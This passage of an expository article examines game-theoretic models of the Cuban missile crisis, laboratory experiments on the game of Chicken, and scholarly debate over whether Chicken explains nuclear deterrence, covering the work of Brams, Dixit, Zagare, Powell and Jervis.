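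The table also implies that the United States would rather have let the missiles stay than gone to war over them. Brams disagrees and quotes Robert Kennedy: "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them." But Kennedy was recalling what he had told the Soviet ambassador, and a bluffer would have said the same. ExComm's private plans for an air strike are better evidence that the United States was resolute, although the president favoured the mildest options throughout that week.

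Whether a strike was worth the risk depended on how likely it was to start a nuclear war. With the running example's payoffs (win 1, compromise 0, lose −1, crash −10), striking is better than accepting the missiles if the chance of war is below 18 percent. Dixit and colleagues report that Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 percent on the day the blockade began, and later between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a crisis working group, and his immediate superiors put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If a strike was at least as dangerous as Kennedy thought the whole crisis was, the United States was irresolute by Kennedy's estimate and resolute by Ellsberg's and his superiors'.

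### A win or a compromise?

The public saw Khrushchev retreat but didn't know that Kennedy had agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said of the Soviet side, "I think the other fellow just blinked." LeMay, who wanted the missiles in Cuba destroyed, thought the United States had lost.

The case for an American win is that Khrushchev gave up the missiles, and he seems to have decided to do so before the secret offer to remove the Jupiters reached him. The Jupiters were obsolete, and Washington already wanted to replace them with a submarine. When the Presidium dismissed Khrushchev two years later, the Cuban venture was one of the main charges against him.

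The outcome was arguably a compromise, because Khrushchev came away with a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of the Jupiter missiles, neither of which he had before. Kennedy's concessions made losing less bad for Khrushchev, as Britain's had for France at Fashoda. In the running example, that puts the Soviet payoff somewhere between −1 and 0, and the American payoff between 0 and 1.

The answer also depends on what counts as swerving. The table counts the blockade as swerving by the United States, so a blockade followed by a Soviet withdrawal is a compromise. But the blockade forced Khrushchev to choose. If swerving means accepting the missiles, Kennedy never swerved, and the crisis ended in an American win with some American concessions.

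### Brams's rival games

If the crisis ended in a compromise, Chicken can't easily explain it, because both sides swerving isn't an equilibrium. Brams therefore changes how the United States ranks the outcomes. In his alternative game, its best outcome is to strike missiles that the Soviet Union keeps in Cuba, and its worst is for the missiles to stay without a strike. Striking missiles that the Soviet Union is removing would be "dishonourable", so it ranks below compromise.

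| | Soviet Union withdraws missiles | Soviet Union keeps missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **United States blockades** | Compromise: 3, 3 | Soviet victory: 1, 4 |
| **United States launches air strike** | "Dishonourable" strike: 2, 2 | "Honourable" strike: 4, 1 |

This game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, because at every outcome one side would gain by switching. If the two sides reached the compromise, the Soviet Union would go back to keeping the missiles. The United States would then strike, the Soviet Union would withdraw, the United States would return to the blockade, and the cycle would start again.

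To explain why the cycle stopped, Brams uses his theory of moves, in which players look ahead through each other's replies. The crisis starts with the blockade in place and the missiles still in Cuba, which is the best outcome for the Soviet Union. If it waits, the United States will strike, the Soviet Union will then withdraw, and play will stop with a payoff of 2 for each side. The United States won't call off the strike, because it expects that the Soviet Union would then go back to keeping its missiles. By withdrawing before the strike, the Soviet Union gets 3 instead of 2.

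Brams's explanation shows why Khrushchev might give up a position that looked like a victory, and why Kennedy might wait for him to do so. Its rule that play can cycle is hard to apply to missiles, because the Soviet Union could hardly have reinstalled them after an air strike. Brams notes this and shows that withdrawing first is still best for the Soviet Union without that move. His explanation depends more on the claim that Kennedy would have struck. Frank Zagare has pointed out that it also begins with the blockade, so it can't explain why Khrushchev sent the missiles or why Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba.

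Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, keep the alternative ranks but drop the theory of moves. They suppose that Kennedy predicts what Khrushchev will do and chooses his own best reply, and that Khrushchev knows how often Kennedy's predictions are right. If they are right with probability p, and the ranks serve as payoffs, Khrushchev's average payoff is 2 + p if he withdraws and 4 − 3p if he keeps the missiles. Withdrawing is therefore better for him when p exceeds 0.5. If keeping the missiles unpunished were worth 10 to him instead of 4, withdrawing would be better only when p exceeded 0.8.

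In ordinary Chicken, being able to predict the opponent's choice is a disadvantage. If Khrushchev knew that Kennedy could foresee his choice perfectly, he would keep the missiles, and Kennedy would have to give way. In the alternative game, Kennedy would respond to the same choice with an air strike. The prediction model therefore works only if the United States was resolute. It also assumes that Khrushchev chose without knowing what Kennedy had done, but he had already seen the blockade begin and was trying to guess what Kennedy would do next.

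### Chicken played day by day

Dixit and colleagues keep the Chicken payoffs and change the timing. They reject the simple story in which Kennedy threatened war and Khrushchev complied. If the threat was bound to work, Khrushchev should have foreseen it and never sent the missiles. He must have thought Kennedy might accept them, perhaps because Kennedy had seemed weak in 1961, both in the failed American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs and when the two leaders met in Vienna.

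Modelling the crisis as a one-sided threat also assumes that each leader controlled his own side. Kennedy wanted a soft blockade close to Cuba, but the Navy mostly followed its standard procedures. The longer either leader held out, the greater the chance that one of the other's subordinates would do something disastrous.

Their model has 13 steps, one for each day from October 16 to October 28. Every day, each side either concedes or holds on. For the United States, conceding would mean accepting the missiles. If neither side concedes, war breaks out with a probability that rises daily and reaches 100 percent on the last day. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1. Each side knows only its own payoff from war, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to −10, so each has a one in ten chance of preferring war to losing. The model's creators call their numbers informed guesses.

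In equilibrium, a side concedes on a given day if its loss from war would exceed a certain threshold. The threshold falls as the danger rises, so only the sides with the least to lose from war are still holding out at the end. The published totals below come from the 2019 version of the paper by Dixit and colleagues.

| October | Chance of war that day if neither concedes | A side concedes if war would cost it more than | Total chance of war so far, as published | Total chance, recalculated from the daily figures |
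|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 1% | 1% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 19% | 13% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 30% | 15% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 46% | 16% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 53% | 16% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 58% | 16% |

The published total, nearly 60 percent in the 2023 version, is higher than the model's inputs allow. For the crisis to last until October 27, each side's loss from war must be below 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The chance of that is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3 percent, so the last two days can add at most about 3 percentage points to the total, but in the published table they add about 13.

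Dixit and colleagues report that their results hardly change when the highest possible cost of war varies from 5 to 20. In a recalculation, however, the total chance of war falls from about 30 percent at 5 to about 9 percent at 20. Halving the daily chance of war on every day but the last leaves the total at about 16 percent, because both sides then hold out longer. Nalebuff found a similar effect in his model of brinkmanship.

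The 16 percent is a forecast from the start of the crisis, before anyone knows how tough the two sides are. It is low because in about 69 percent of the model's crises, one side concedes by October 21. But the real Khrushchev couldn't have conceded by then, because he didn't yet know that Washington had found the missiles.

The daily figures imply a much greater danger in the actual crisis, in which neither side conceded before October 28. They put the chance of getting that far without a war at only 4 percent. The world may have been that lucky, but the daily figures seem more likely to be too high, because they use Kennedy's 20 percent as the risk for a single day and he was probably thinking of the whole crisis.

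The model offers a reason for sending the missiles, since a tough Khrushchev facing an apparently weak Kennedy had a good chance of winning. By October 22 the Presidium had decided that it would eventually give way, which in the model suggests that its loss from war would have been about 4.3, less than half the maximum. But Dixit and colleagues add that both sides may simply have underestimated the danger until the last two days. Their model, like Powell's auction, does not allow for a negotiated settlement. The crisis ends when one side concedes or war breaks out, so Khrushchev's letters and the Jupiter missiles play no part.

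### Why Cuba didn't end like 1914

In 2025, Zagare compared the Cuban crisis with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the July crisis of 1914, using the escalation game he built with Marc Kilgour. In that game, a challenger whose demand meets limited resistance must choose between settling and escalating.

In this game, the defender's willingness to resist in a limited way is separate from its willingness to fight an all-out war, and the challenger is sure of neither. If the defender offers limited resistance, the challenger still has to guess whether it would also go to war.

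| Crisis | Challenger | Defender's response | What the challenger believed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary | Russia gave way | Russia wouldn't resist | Austria-Hungary won |
| July 1914 | Austria-Hungary | Russia mobilised partially | Russia would stop there | War |
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet Union | The United States imposed a blockade | The United States might well go further | Settlement |

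The blockade surprised Khrushchev, just as Russia's partial mobilisation had surprised Vienna, but he took it and other signals as evidence that the United States would fight. At the Presidium meeting of October 25, he reasoned that the Americans would fire back if Soviet forces fired, and he proposed trading the missiles for a guarantee of Cuba's safety.

Suppose a challenger gets 0 by settling, 1 if it escalates and the defender backs down, and −10 if they go to war. It should escalate only if the chance that the defender will fight is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Suppose too that it expects only 20 of every 100 defenders to put up limited resistance, such as a blockade. If 4 of those 20 would also go to war, the chance of war if the challenger escalates after meeting limited resistance is 20 percent, and it should settle. If only 1 would, the chance is 5 percent, and it should escalate.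 The blockade of Cuba prevented war only because Khrushchev thought that a government willing to impose one would probably go further.

If Cuba is included, the same rules have to account for a settlement as well as a surrender and a war. The Presidium's records also provide evidence of Khrushchev's beliefs that doesn't depend on how the crisis ended. But in this game, war comes only from a decision to escalate, so the game leaves out the possibility that a submarine captain fires by mistake.

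### Where the simple table fits best

Khrushchev's two letters are good evidence that he was playing Chicken, because his demands changed with what he expected Kennedy to do. Early on October 26, he received reports that the Americans were preparing to attack the next day, and he sent the first letter, which was conciliatory. He then saw that the Navy was letting civilian ships through the blockade and learned that the influential American columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. On October 27, he sent the second letter, which added that trade to his demands.

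Kennedy set no deadline when he announced the blockade on October 22, and by October 25 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, was warning ExComm that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". Without a deadline, Khrushchev had time to back down, but he also had time to finish the missile sites. The usual advice for Chicken is to commit irreversibly before the other player does, as a driver would by throwing away the steering wheel, but neither leader did this. Kennedy came closest on October 27, when he combined a demand for a quick answer with a secret concession.

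The simple table also assumes that a side that gives way is safe from the crash. Khrushchev couldn't be sure of that while LeMay and the other military chiefs wanted to attack whatever he did. Dixit and colleagues point out that if he had thought Kennedy couldn't restrain them, he would have gained nothing by giving in.

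## How do people play Chicken in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, people go straight about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts, or somewhat more often. Their play departs from that equilibrium when two separate groups face each other, or when each player gets private advice that it is in both players' interest to follow. Because the stakes are points or small amounts of money, these experiments are a better test of how people reason about the game than of how they would behave near a real disaster.

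### How often people go straight

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah ran the best-known early experiments in the mid-1960s. They had pairs of people play Chicken many times and made the crash worse in some games than in others. Players went straight less often when the crash was worse. The mixed equilibrium also predicts a decrease when the crash becomes worse for both players.

In *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games* (1979), the psychologist Andrew Colman tested whether it matters how an experimenter presents the game. He had 80 students at the University of Leicester play in pairs for 30 rounds, excluding anyone who already knew some game theory. Winning was worth 4, compromise 3, losing 2 and a crash 1. One group saw these numbers in a table and played for points. A second won real money. A third received money at the start and could only lose it, with every payoff 4 lower than in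 the other versions.

The fourth group read a story about two firms that sell fresh vegetables on the same small island. Each morning, each firm sends its goods by air or by sea. If only one firm flies, it reaches the market first and makes four times the minimum profit, while its rival makes double the minimum. If both use the sea, each makes three times the minimum. If both fly, the cargo has to wait for a larger aircraft, and each makes only the minimum. Flying corresponds to Straight and shipping by sea to Swerve.

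In all four versions, the mixed equilibrium is to go straight half the time.

| Version | Went straight in round 1 | Went straight over all 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Real money to win | 10 of 20 | 49% |
| Money to keep | 6 of 18 | 57% |
| Points in a table | 10 of 20 | about 65% |
| Vegetable story | 13 of 20 | 69% |

In the first round, 39 of the 78 players whose results survive went straight, exactly the equilibrium share. This is weak evidence for the equilibrium, because people choosing at random would also have split about evenly. Over all 30 rounds, players went straight about 60 percent of the time, roughly as in earlier Chicken experiments. Whenever more than half of all choices are Straight, crashes must outnumber compromises. The difference here was about 19 percent of rounds, and in the vegetable story it was 37 percent, so at least those shares of rounds ended in a crash, the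 worst outcome for both players.

The extra crashes lowered players' payoffs. Against an opponent who goes straight 69 percent of the time, going straight earns 1.9 on average and swerving earns 2.3. If players were learning from their results, they should have become more cautious, but in three of the four versions they became slightly less so. This change was not statistically reliable, and neither were most of the differences between the versions, though players in the vegetable story were clearly less cautious than those who could win money.

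Colman used the same design to test the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a story about two restaurant owners deciding whether to stage an expensive floor show. Players cooperated 29 percent of the time, compared with swerving 40 percent of the time in Chicken. The worse result when both players stand firm in Chicken made people more careful, but the gap is smaller than theory suggests. One-round reasoning predicts no cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 50 percent swerving in this version of Chicken.

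Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated equilibria, good and bad*, found that people playing Chicken without outside advice came very close to the equilibrium, closer than in earlier experiments.

### Taking turns to win

When a pair plays many rounds, the players can take turns winning instead of both swerving. In each round of turn-taking they play one of the game's two pure equilibria, so turn-taking, unlike mutual swerving, needs no punishment to sustain it.

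The hard part is starting to alternate. In the running example (win 1, compromise 0, lose −1, crash −10), suppose the drivers can't talk. Each plays the mixed equilibrium, going straight 10 percent of the time, until one of them wins, and then they alternate. One driver wins alone in 18 percent of rounds, so the first win takes five or six rounds on average. With Colman's payoffs it would take two. Once they alternate, the first winner is never more than one win ahead, so neither driver has much reason to fight over who wins first.

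In Colman's game, turn-taking and compromise both average 3, and his players don't seem to have alternated from round to round. They tended to repeat a choice for at least two rounds, and for three or four when playing for money. *Self-concept in fairness and rule establishment during a competitive game* uses payoffs like those of the running example. Turn-taking and compromise are again worth the same, so a pair has no obvious reason to settle on either. According to the paper, Chicken suits the study of how rules form because players can't easily reach a consensus.

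Compromise seems to have been unsteady too. In the version of Colman's experiment where players kept their money, caution dropped around round 11, recovered, and dropped again around round 18. Colman speculated that players became careful when they noticed their money running out, and that by round 15 both players in a pair were swerving often enough to tempt some to take advantage. Their partners would then have retaliated, and the pairs would have had to become cautious again.

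Colman's students knew they would play 30 rounds, so a player who broke a compromise in the last one faced no retaliation. In *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Engle-Warnick (2007) removed that fixed end point from Chicken and Hawk–Dove to compare how the history of play affects the next decision in different games.

Adding players makes any arrangement harder to keep. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person, and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1997) designed a contest between teams for things like territory or higher wages, which benefit every member of the winning team whether or not that member took any risk. Each player would therefore prefer that a teammate stand firm, which creates a game of Chicken inside each team as well as between the teams. They compared teams of two with the ordinary two-person game and with a single group of four.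 Two drivers who take turns have to remember whose turn it is, while teams also have to agree on which member bears the risk when their turn comes.

### One group or two

Evolutionary theory predicts that a single population should settle at the mixed equilibrium. If two populations meet only each other, it predicts that one should go straight and the other swerve. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested both predictions with the same people and the same payoffs. During each 120-second period, players could change their choice at any moment, and their earnings built up continuously.

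In the one-population version, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. In the two-population version, it moved clearly toward a pure equilibrium that paid one side far more than the other. The people and payoffs were the same in both versions, so the rule about who met whom must have produced the inequality.

Most real populations lie between these two cases. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann therefore ran a Hawk–Dove experiment, also in continuous time, that gave encounters with the other group a weight from 0 to 1. At 0, people are matched only within their own group, and at 1 only with the other group.

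The theory predicts what happens in the running example if Reds start out going straight a little more than 10 percent of the time and Blues a little less. If fewer than half of encounters are between groups, a Red mostly meets other Reds, finds the road too dangerous and swerves more, so the difference shrinks. If more than half are between groups, a Red mostly meets the more cautious Blues and goes straight more, so the difference grows. When 80 percent of encounters are between groups, the Blues end up always swerving, but only half the Reds go straight, because a Red still sometimes meets another Red. The split is complete, with all Reds going straight and all Blues swerving, only when at least 90 percent of encounters are between groups.

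### Which advice people follow

In theory, a referee who privately recommends a move to each driver can raise both drivers' earnings. In experiments, whether people follow the recommendations depends on the outcome the referee is aiming for. Duffy and Feltovich told players how often each combination of recommendations would come up, then showed each player only their own. In the "good" version, following the recommendations was an equilibrium and paid better than any fair mixture of the ordinary equilibria. In the "bad" version, following them was also an equilibrium but paid worse than any of the ordinary ones.

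Following bad advice can be an equilibrium if neither driver gains by disobeying alone. Take the game with payoffs 7, 6, 2 and 0, and suppose the referee draws one of seven cards at random. Three have row going straight and column swerving, three have the reverse, and one has both going straight. A driver told to swerve knows that the other has been told to go straight, so he obeys. A driver told to go straight faces a one-in-four chance of a crash, but he obeys too, because he gets 5.25 on average by going straight and 5 by swerving. Each driver averages only 3.86, compared with 4.5 if a coin toss decided who swerved.

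Duffy and Feltovich found that players followed recommendations only if they came from a correlated equilibrium that paid better than the available Nash equilibria. Players also didn't follow recommendations that would have paid well but weren't an equilibrium.

Good advice can also fail if people doubt that the other player will follow it. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) gave players private recommendations in a Hawk–Dove game and found that they were reluctant to follow some of them. People did follow the same recommendations when they played against robots that always obeyed. This was true even when another person collected the robot's earnings, so the reluctance didn't come from dislike of an unequal result.

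In the three-card version of the 7, 6, 2, 0 game, a driver told to swerve should obey only if he thinks that drivers told to go straight do so at least two-thirds of the time. If they obey less often, the other driver is likely enough to swerve that he does better by going straight. A mediator therefore has to convince each side that the other will follow its instructions.

Players might also learn to coordinate without an adviser. If each player shifts toward choices that would have earned him more in past rounds, then in theory their long-run pattern of play will approach some correlated equilibrium, which could be efficient or involve many crashes. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) designed a Chicken experiment to test whether such patterns appear and, if so, whether they are fair and efficient.

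### Escalating, talking and locking in

In ordinary Chicken, each player makes one decision, but a crisis usually builds up over time. Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner (2011), in *Escalation Bargaining*, created a game in which players can escalate and compared it with an equivalent game of Chicken. Both players ended up worse off than they needed to be significantly more often when they could escalate. The paper's rational analysis hadn't predicted this, so the researchers looked for psychological causes.

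Playing in steps may lead to more crashes because each step gives a player something to defend, even though it also gives him another chance to back out. A retreat after three steps may feel worse than a retreat at the start. If that is the cause, experiments with the plain two-by-two game understate how often people crash. *The long road to nowhere*, an account from CeDEx, the experimental economics centre at the University of Nottingham, suggests industrial negotiations as an especially relevant case.

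Talking helps less in Chicken than in games driven by fear. In an experiment with three players on each side, teammates talked among themselves, met the other team, and then talked privately again before each person decided whether to join the contest. Some groups played Assurance, a relative of the Stag Hunt, in which the only reason to compete is fear that the other side will. Nobody in these groups ended up competing. The groups that played Chicken, where the reason to compete is greed, did not achieve this. This fits Glenn Snyder's warning that reassurance suits a frightened opponent better than one who is testing how far he can go.

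Evidence on binding commitments is thinner. Psychologists were already studying the question by 1970, when Deutsch and Lewicki published *"Locking-in" effects during a game of Chicken*. More recent experiments by Chlaß and Miettinen were about dividing money, where a failed deal, unlike a crash in Chicken, leaves nobody worse off than before.

### What small stakes can show about disasters

The best argument for these experiments is that the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the prediction is fixed before play begins. A historian can always find preferences that fit a past crisis. Unlike a historian studying a crisis such as Fashoda, an experimenter can also change one condition and hold the rest fixed, as Oprea and colleagues did with the matching rule.

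Even so, experimenters have imperfect control over payoffs. Colman asked players after every round how satisfied they were. The payoffs explained only about half the variation in their answers, so players presumably also cared about things like beating the other person or relieving boredom. Of the players who commented clearly on their partners afterwards, 21 were negative, calling them selfish, pig-headed and, in one case, "A bit of a capitalist". The overall pattern was much the same among the pairs whose satisfaction followed the payoffs most closely.

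Defenders can also argue that the size of the stakes shouldn't matter, because the odds in the mixed equilibrium depend only on the ratio between two payoff gaps. Gaps of one cent and nine cents give the same odds as gaps of one province and nine provinces. This argument assumes that people treat large and small sums alike, which Colman's results give some reason to doubt. Players who could win real money swerved more often than those who played for points, although that difference alone wasn't statistically significant.

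A bigger obstacle is that the worst outcome in the laboratory is rarely very bad. Colman's worst outcome was a small profit. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* uses the snowdrift game, a form of Chicken in which two drivers on either side of a snowdrift can shovel or stay in the car. At worst, neither gets home. Experimenters can't impose losses on volunteers that come close to those of a war. If the crash payoff in the running example were −1,000 instead of −10, each driver would go straight once in 1,000 rounds in equilibrium, and they would crash once in a million, which is too rare for any experiment to check. Even a 1 percent crash rate is hard to measure, because 1,000 rounds would produce only about ten crashes, give or take three.

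Small stakes might make people more reckless than leaders in a crisis, since nothing terrible can happen to them. But the setting can have the opposite effect. Colman thought his vegetable sellers took more risks because Western business culture admires risk-taking. A cabinet that believes national honour is at stake may feel a similar pull towards risk, which a table of points wouldn't capture. So it is unclear whether laboratory play overstates or understates the danger.

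Laboratory players can also crash, lose a few points and adjust, and the continuous-time experiments depend on hundreds of such adjustments within two minutes. Governments get few such chances, and none after a nuclear war. The way two groups split into winners and losers is good evidence about how habits form among people who meet often. For a single confrontation between strangers, the closest laboratory evidence is the first round, when Colman's players divided 39 to 39.

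## Does the Chicken model describe how states behave under threat?

Chicken fits some crises, but it doesn't explain why hostile states usually leave each other alone. In the basic game, mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium, yet the nuclear powers have almost always avoided war with each other since 1945. Frank Zagare therefore rejects Chicken as a basis for deterrence theory, the study of how threats stop opponents from acting. Other theorists keep its payoffs and add a shared risk of accident. Statistics on past crises partly support both views. They are stronger evidence against the tactic of making it impossible to back down, like a driver throwing out the steering wheel, than against the payoffs.

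### Zagare's objection, step by step

Zagare's target is *classical deterrence theory*, his name for the work of Schelling, Kahn, Glenn Snyder and others on how fear of nuclear retaliation kept the peace during the Cold War. As Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, point out, these writers believed that no rational leader would choose nuclear war. Chicken turns that belief into an assumption, since both drivers rank the crash last. The objection then goes as follows:

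1. Both governments would rather lose a dispute than fight a nuclear war.
2. If one of them attacks first, the other does better to give way than to retaliate.
3. Each government therefore gains by moving first, and the status quo, in which neither moves, isn't an equilibrium.
4. Neither superpower attacked the other, even in the 1950s, when the United States had a large nuclear lead.
5. Classical theorists explained this by saying that each government feared retaliation, although retaliating would be against the other's interests.

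Zagare thinks the fifth step contradicts the second, because the same government is rational when it decides whether to attack and irrational when it decides how to answer an attack. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect the United States to be "vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". A theorist who can switch between the two assumptions can explain any outcome. Zagare's example in *Double deterrence* (2023) is nuclear proliferation, which some classical theorists favour for countries such as Iran while others, starting from the same assumptions, oppose it.

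The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and wanted the United States to attack first. The economist Alexander Field argued in 2014 that von Neumann saw the rivalry as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Since no attack came, Field concluded that game theory offers little guidance about conflict and that deterrence worked because leaders are human rather than entirely rational.

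Zagare replies that moving first brings no advantage in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the victim would rather fight than surrender and will hit back. If von Neumann had any game in mind, it was probably Chicken. Zagare also notes that Field's explanation reverses Schelling's. Schelling holds that fear of irrational retaliation restrains rational leaders, whereas Field holds that leaders are irrational to hold back, because a rational victim wouldn't retaliate.

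### Is the contradiction real?

The answer depends on what "irrational" means. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, counts players as rational if they act to further their goals, even if those goals are emotional or disastrous. By that definition, a government that wants revenge more than it fears destruction is resolute rather than irrational, and Brodie's advice amounts to making the enemy think the United States might be resolute.

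A rational attacker can take that possibility into account, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to be rational one moment and irrational the next. In the running example (win 1, compromise 0, lose −1, crash −10), the attacker should hold back, like the challenger in the Cuban crisis, if the chance of retaliation is more than about 9 percent.

Zagare's charge holds against anyone who assumes that all governments prefer surrender to nuclear war and know this about each other. In that case no government would expect retaliation, so the threat of it would deter no one. The dispute is therefore about whether a theory should fix these preferences, as Chicken does, or let them vary between governments.

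### Peace backed by retaliation

Zagare and Kilgour let the players' preferences vary. Their *perfect deterrence theory* is named after Selten's subgame perfection, a test that every threat in the theory must pass. They call a threat *credible*, in a narrower sense than usual, if its maker would rather carry it out than give in. They call it *capable* if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than under the status quo.

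Their game for two states that would each like to change the status quo goes like this:

1. Each side decides whether to wait or attack, without knowing what the other has decided.
2. If both wait, the status quo continues. If both attack, there is a war.
3. If only one attacks, the other can hit back, which also means war, or give in and lose.

Suppose both sides are resolute, with a payoff of −0.5 for war instead of −10. These are Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, but a side that is attacked can now retaliate. It gets −0.5 by retaliating and −1 by giving in, so it retaliates.

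| | Blue waits and would retaliate | Blue attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Red waits and would retaliate** | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| **Red attacks** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If both sides wait, attacking would lower either side's payoff from 0 to −0.5, so peace is an equilibrium. It passes Selten's test because each side really would retaliate if attacked. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side that waited while the other attacked would end up in the same war.

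With these payoffs, the warlike equilibrium is rather fragile, since waiting is better if there is any chance that the other side will wait too. The equilibrium is more dangerous if striking first brings a military advantage. Suppose a side gets −0.5 if it attacks a side that waited, −0.6 if both attack, and −0.8 if it waits and then has to retaliate. Each side should then attack if it thinks the other is more than 71 percent likely to attack. Two governments that want peace could frighten each other into war, as in the Stag Hunt.

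If war is worth −10 to both sides, a victim gives in and the game becomes Chicken again. If only one side would rather fight than give in, that side attacks and wins. Peace is possible when both would rather fight than give in, the same preference that ruins cooperation in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

Deterrence can work even if neither side is sure that the other is resolute. An attacker for whom war is worth −0.5 holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above two-thirds, while one that dreads war holds back at 9 percent. If both governments put the chance above two-thirds, neither attacks, whatever its own preferences. Zagare and Kilgour call this type of equilibrium *sure-thing deterrence*.

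Stephen Walt, a political scientist, complained in 1999 that this work merely reinvented the central elements of the old theory. Zagare answers that the old theory does not allow for governments that differ in how resolute they are or how much they dislike the status quo. Walt's criticism is fair for uncertain threats, which Ellsberg and Schelling had already analysed. The equilibrium in which both sides are known to be resolute is a clearer departure from Chicken.

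### Who has to take the last step?

In many disputes, only one side wants a change. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, models these disputes with a challenger who can make a demand or leave things alone. If the challenger makes a demand, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights.

| Who would rather fight than give way? | What the challenger would do if the defender resisted | What the defender would do if challenged | Result |
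|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Back down | Resist | No demand |
| Only the defender | Back down | Resist | No demand |
| Only the challenger | Fight | Concede | The defender concedes |
| Both | Fight | Resist | No demand |
| Both, and the challenger also prefers war to the status quo | Fight | Resist | War |

The preferences in the first row are those of Chicken, yet the status quo survives. The challenger would have to take the last step into war and is unwilling to, so the defender can safely resist without either side making an irrational threat. Peace therefore fails in Chicken as much because of the order of moves as because of the preferences.

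This result supports Schelling's advice that governments leave the opponent the last clear chance to avoid a collision, as the Western Allies did with the Berlin airlift.

In the last row, the defender's threat is credible but not capable. The challenger dislikes the status quo more than it dislikes war, so the defender cannot deter it by being more determined. If the status quo is worth −0.6 to the challenger and a war −0.5, it attacks even though it knows the defender will fight. Zagare (2023) thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept the nuclear weapons on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up.

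The same essay adds a third state. A "cautious" challenger fights a defender only if it expects a second challenger to join in, so how well the defender deters one may depend on what the other is likely to do. Two-player Chicken can't represent this problem. Zagare applies the three-state analysis to a world with two dissatisfied major nuclear powers.

### How terrible should war be?

Classical theorists usually argue that the more destructive a war would be, the less likely it is. Zagare agrees only up to a point. War has to be worse than the status quo for the threat of it to deter anyone, but if war is worse than surrender, the threat isn't credible. In the running example, a known threat is useful only if the payoff from war is between 0 and −1.

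Zagare therefore favours small nuclear forces and opposes both an "overkill" capability and the spread of nuclear weapons. His 2004 article, *Reconciling rationality with deterrence*, calls both the logic and the prescriptions of the classical theory deficient. By contrast, Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, two prominent classical theorists, argued for letting some more countries have nuclear weapons.

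An all-out nuclear war, however, seems to fall far outside Zagare's range. A government might fight one rather than accept conquest, but it is hard to believe that any would do so to keep half of Berlin. Perfect deterrence theory can still explain restraint over Berlin if each side thought the other might be willing to fight such a war over the city. But then peace depended on each side's uncertainty about the other's resolve, as the classical theorists had argued.

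### The reply from shared risk

Theorists such as Powell still assume that states see nuclear war as the worst outcome, and they argue that threats can be credible because a crisis might get out of hand.

To see how this answers Zagare, suppose any attack carries a probability r of disaster before the victim has time to give way. If the other side waits, the attacker gets 1 with probability 1 − r and −10 with probability r, an average of 1 − 11r. That is below 0 if r is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Waiting is then better than attacking whatever the other side does, so peace is the only equilibrium, and no government has to act against its own interests. If the payoff from war were −1,000 instead of −10, a risk of one in a thousand would be enough.

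This repair also changes the game, because trying to win is now worth less than compromising, so the players no longer have the preferences of Chicken. In Zagare's account, peace holds because the players prefer war to surrender, whereas in Powell's shared-risk account it holds because trying to win is too risky. The two accounts therefore disagree about arsenals. Extra destructive power eventually weakens a threat in Zagare's account, while in Powell's it means that a smaller chance of accident is enough to deter.

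The argument then depends on whether crises can get out of control. Powell concedes that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that they can, but says later research on nuclear accidents and the command of nuclear forces has filled much of the gap. He also cites Trachtenberg's finding that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence Soviet choices. This shows that leaders acted as if the risk were real, but not how large it was or whether a leader would have taken the last step into war.

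### Jervis between the two camps

Robert Jervis once admitted that he had gained insight into deterrence only by working out which tactics should succeed in Chicken. By 1979, he thought some of the recommended tactics defied common sense. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he wrote that the superpowers "have not behaved like reckless teenagers". They had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counted 1973. In the crises they did have, both made concessions to stay away from the brink, and he increasingly saw the Cuban missile crisis as a compromise.

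Zagare quotes the remark about teenagers as evidence against Schelling. But in the same article, Jervis explains the caution of the superpowers partly by Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. He argues that governments start a confrontation only for very strong reasons, because it can get out of control and destroy both sides within days or hours. He cites a study by Alexander George and Richard Smoke that found that states rarely challenged a deterrent threat unless they believed they could calculate and control the risks.

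Jervis was answering John Mueller, who thought the memory of the Second World War would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Mueller compared nuclear war and a repeat of the Second World War to jumping from the fiftieth floor and the fifth, neither of which tempts anyone who enjoys life. Jervis replied that a government can sometimes hope to win a conventional war quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. Most people in the defeated countries also survived the Second World War and many later prospered, which nobody could count on after a nuclear war.

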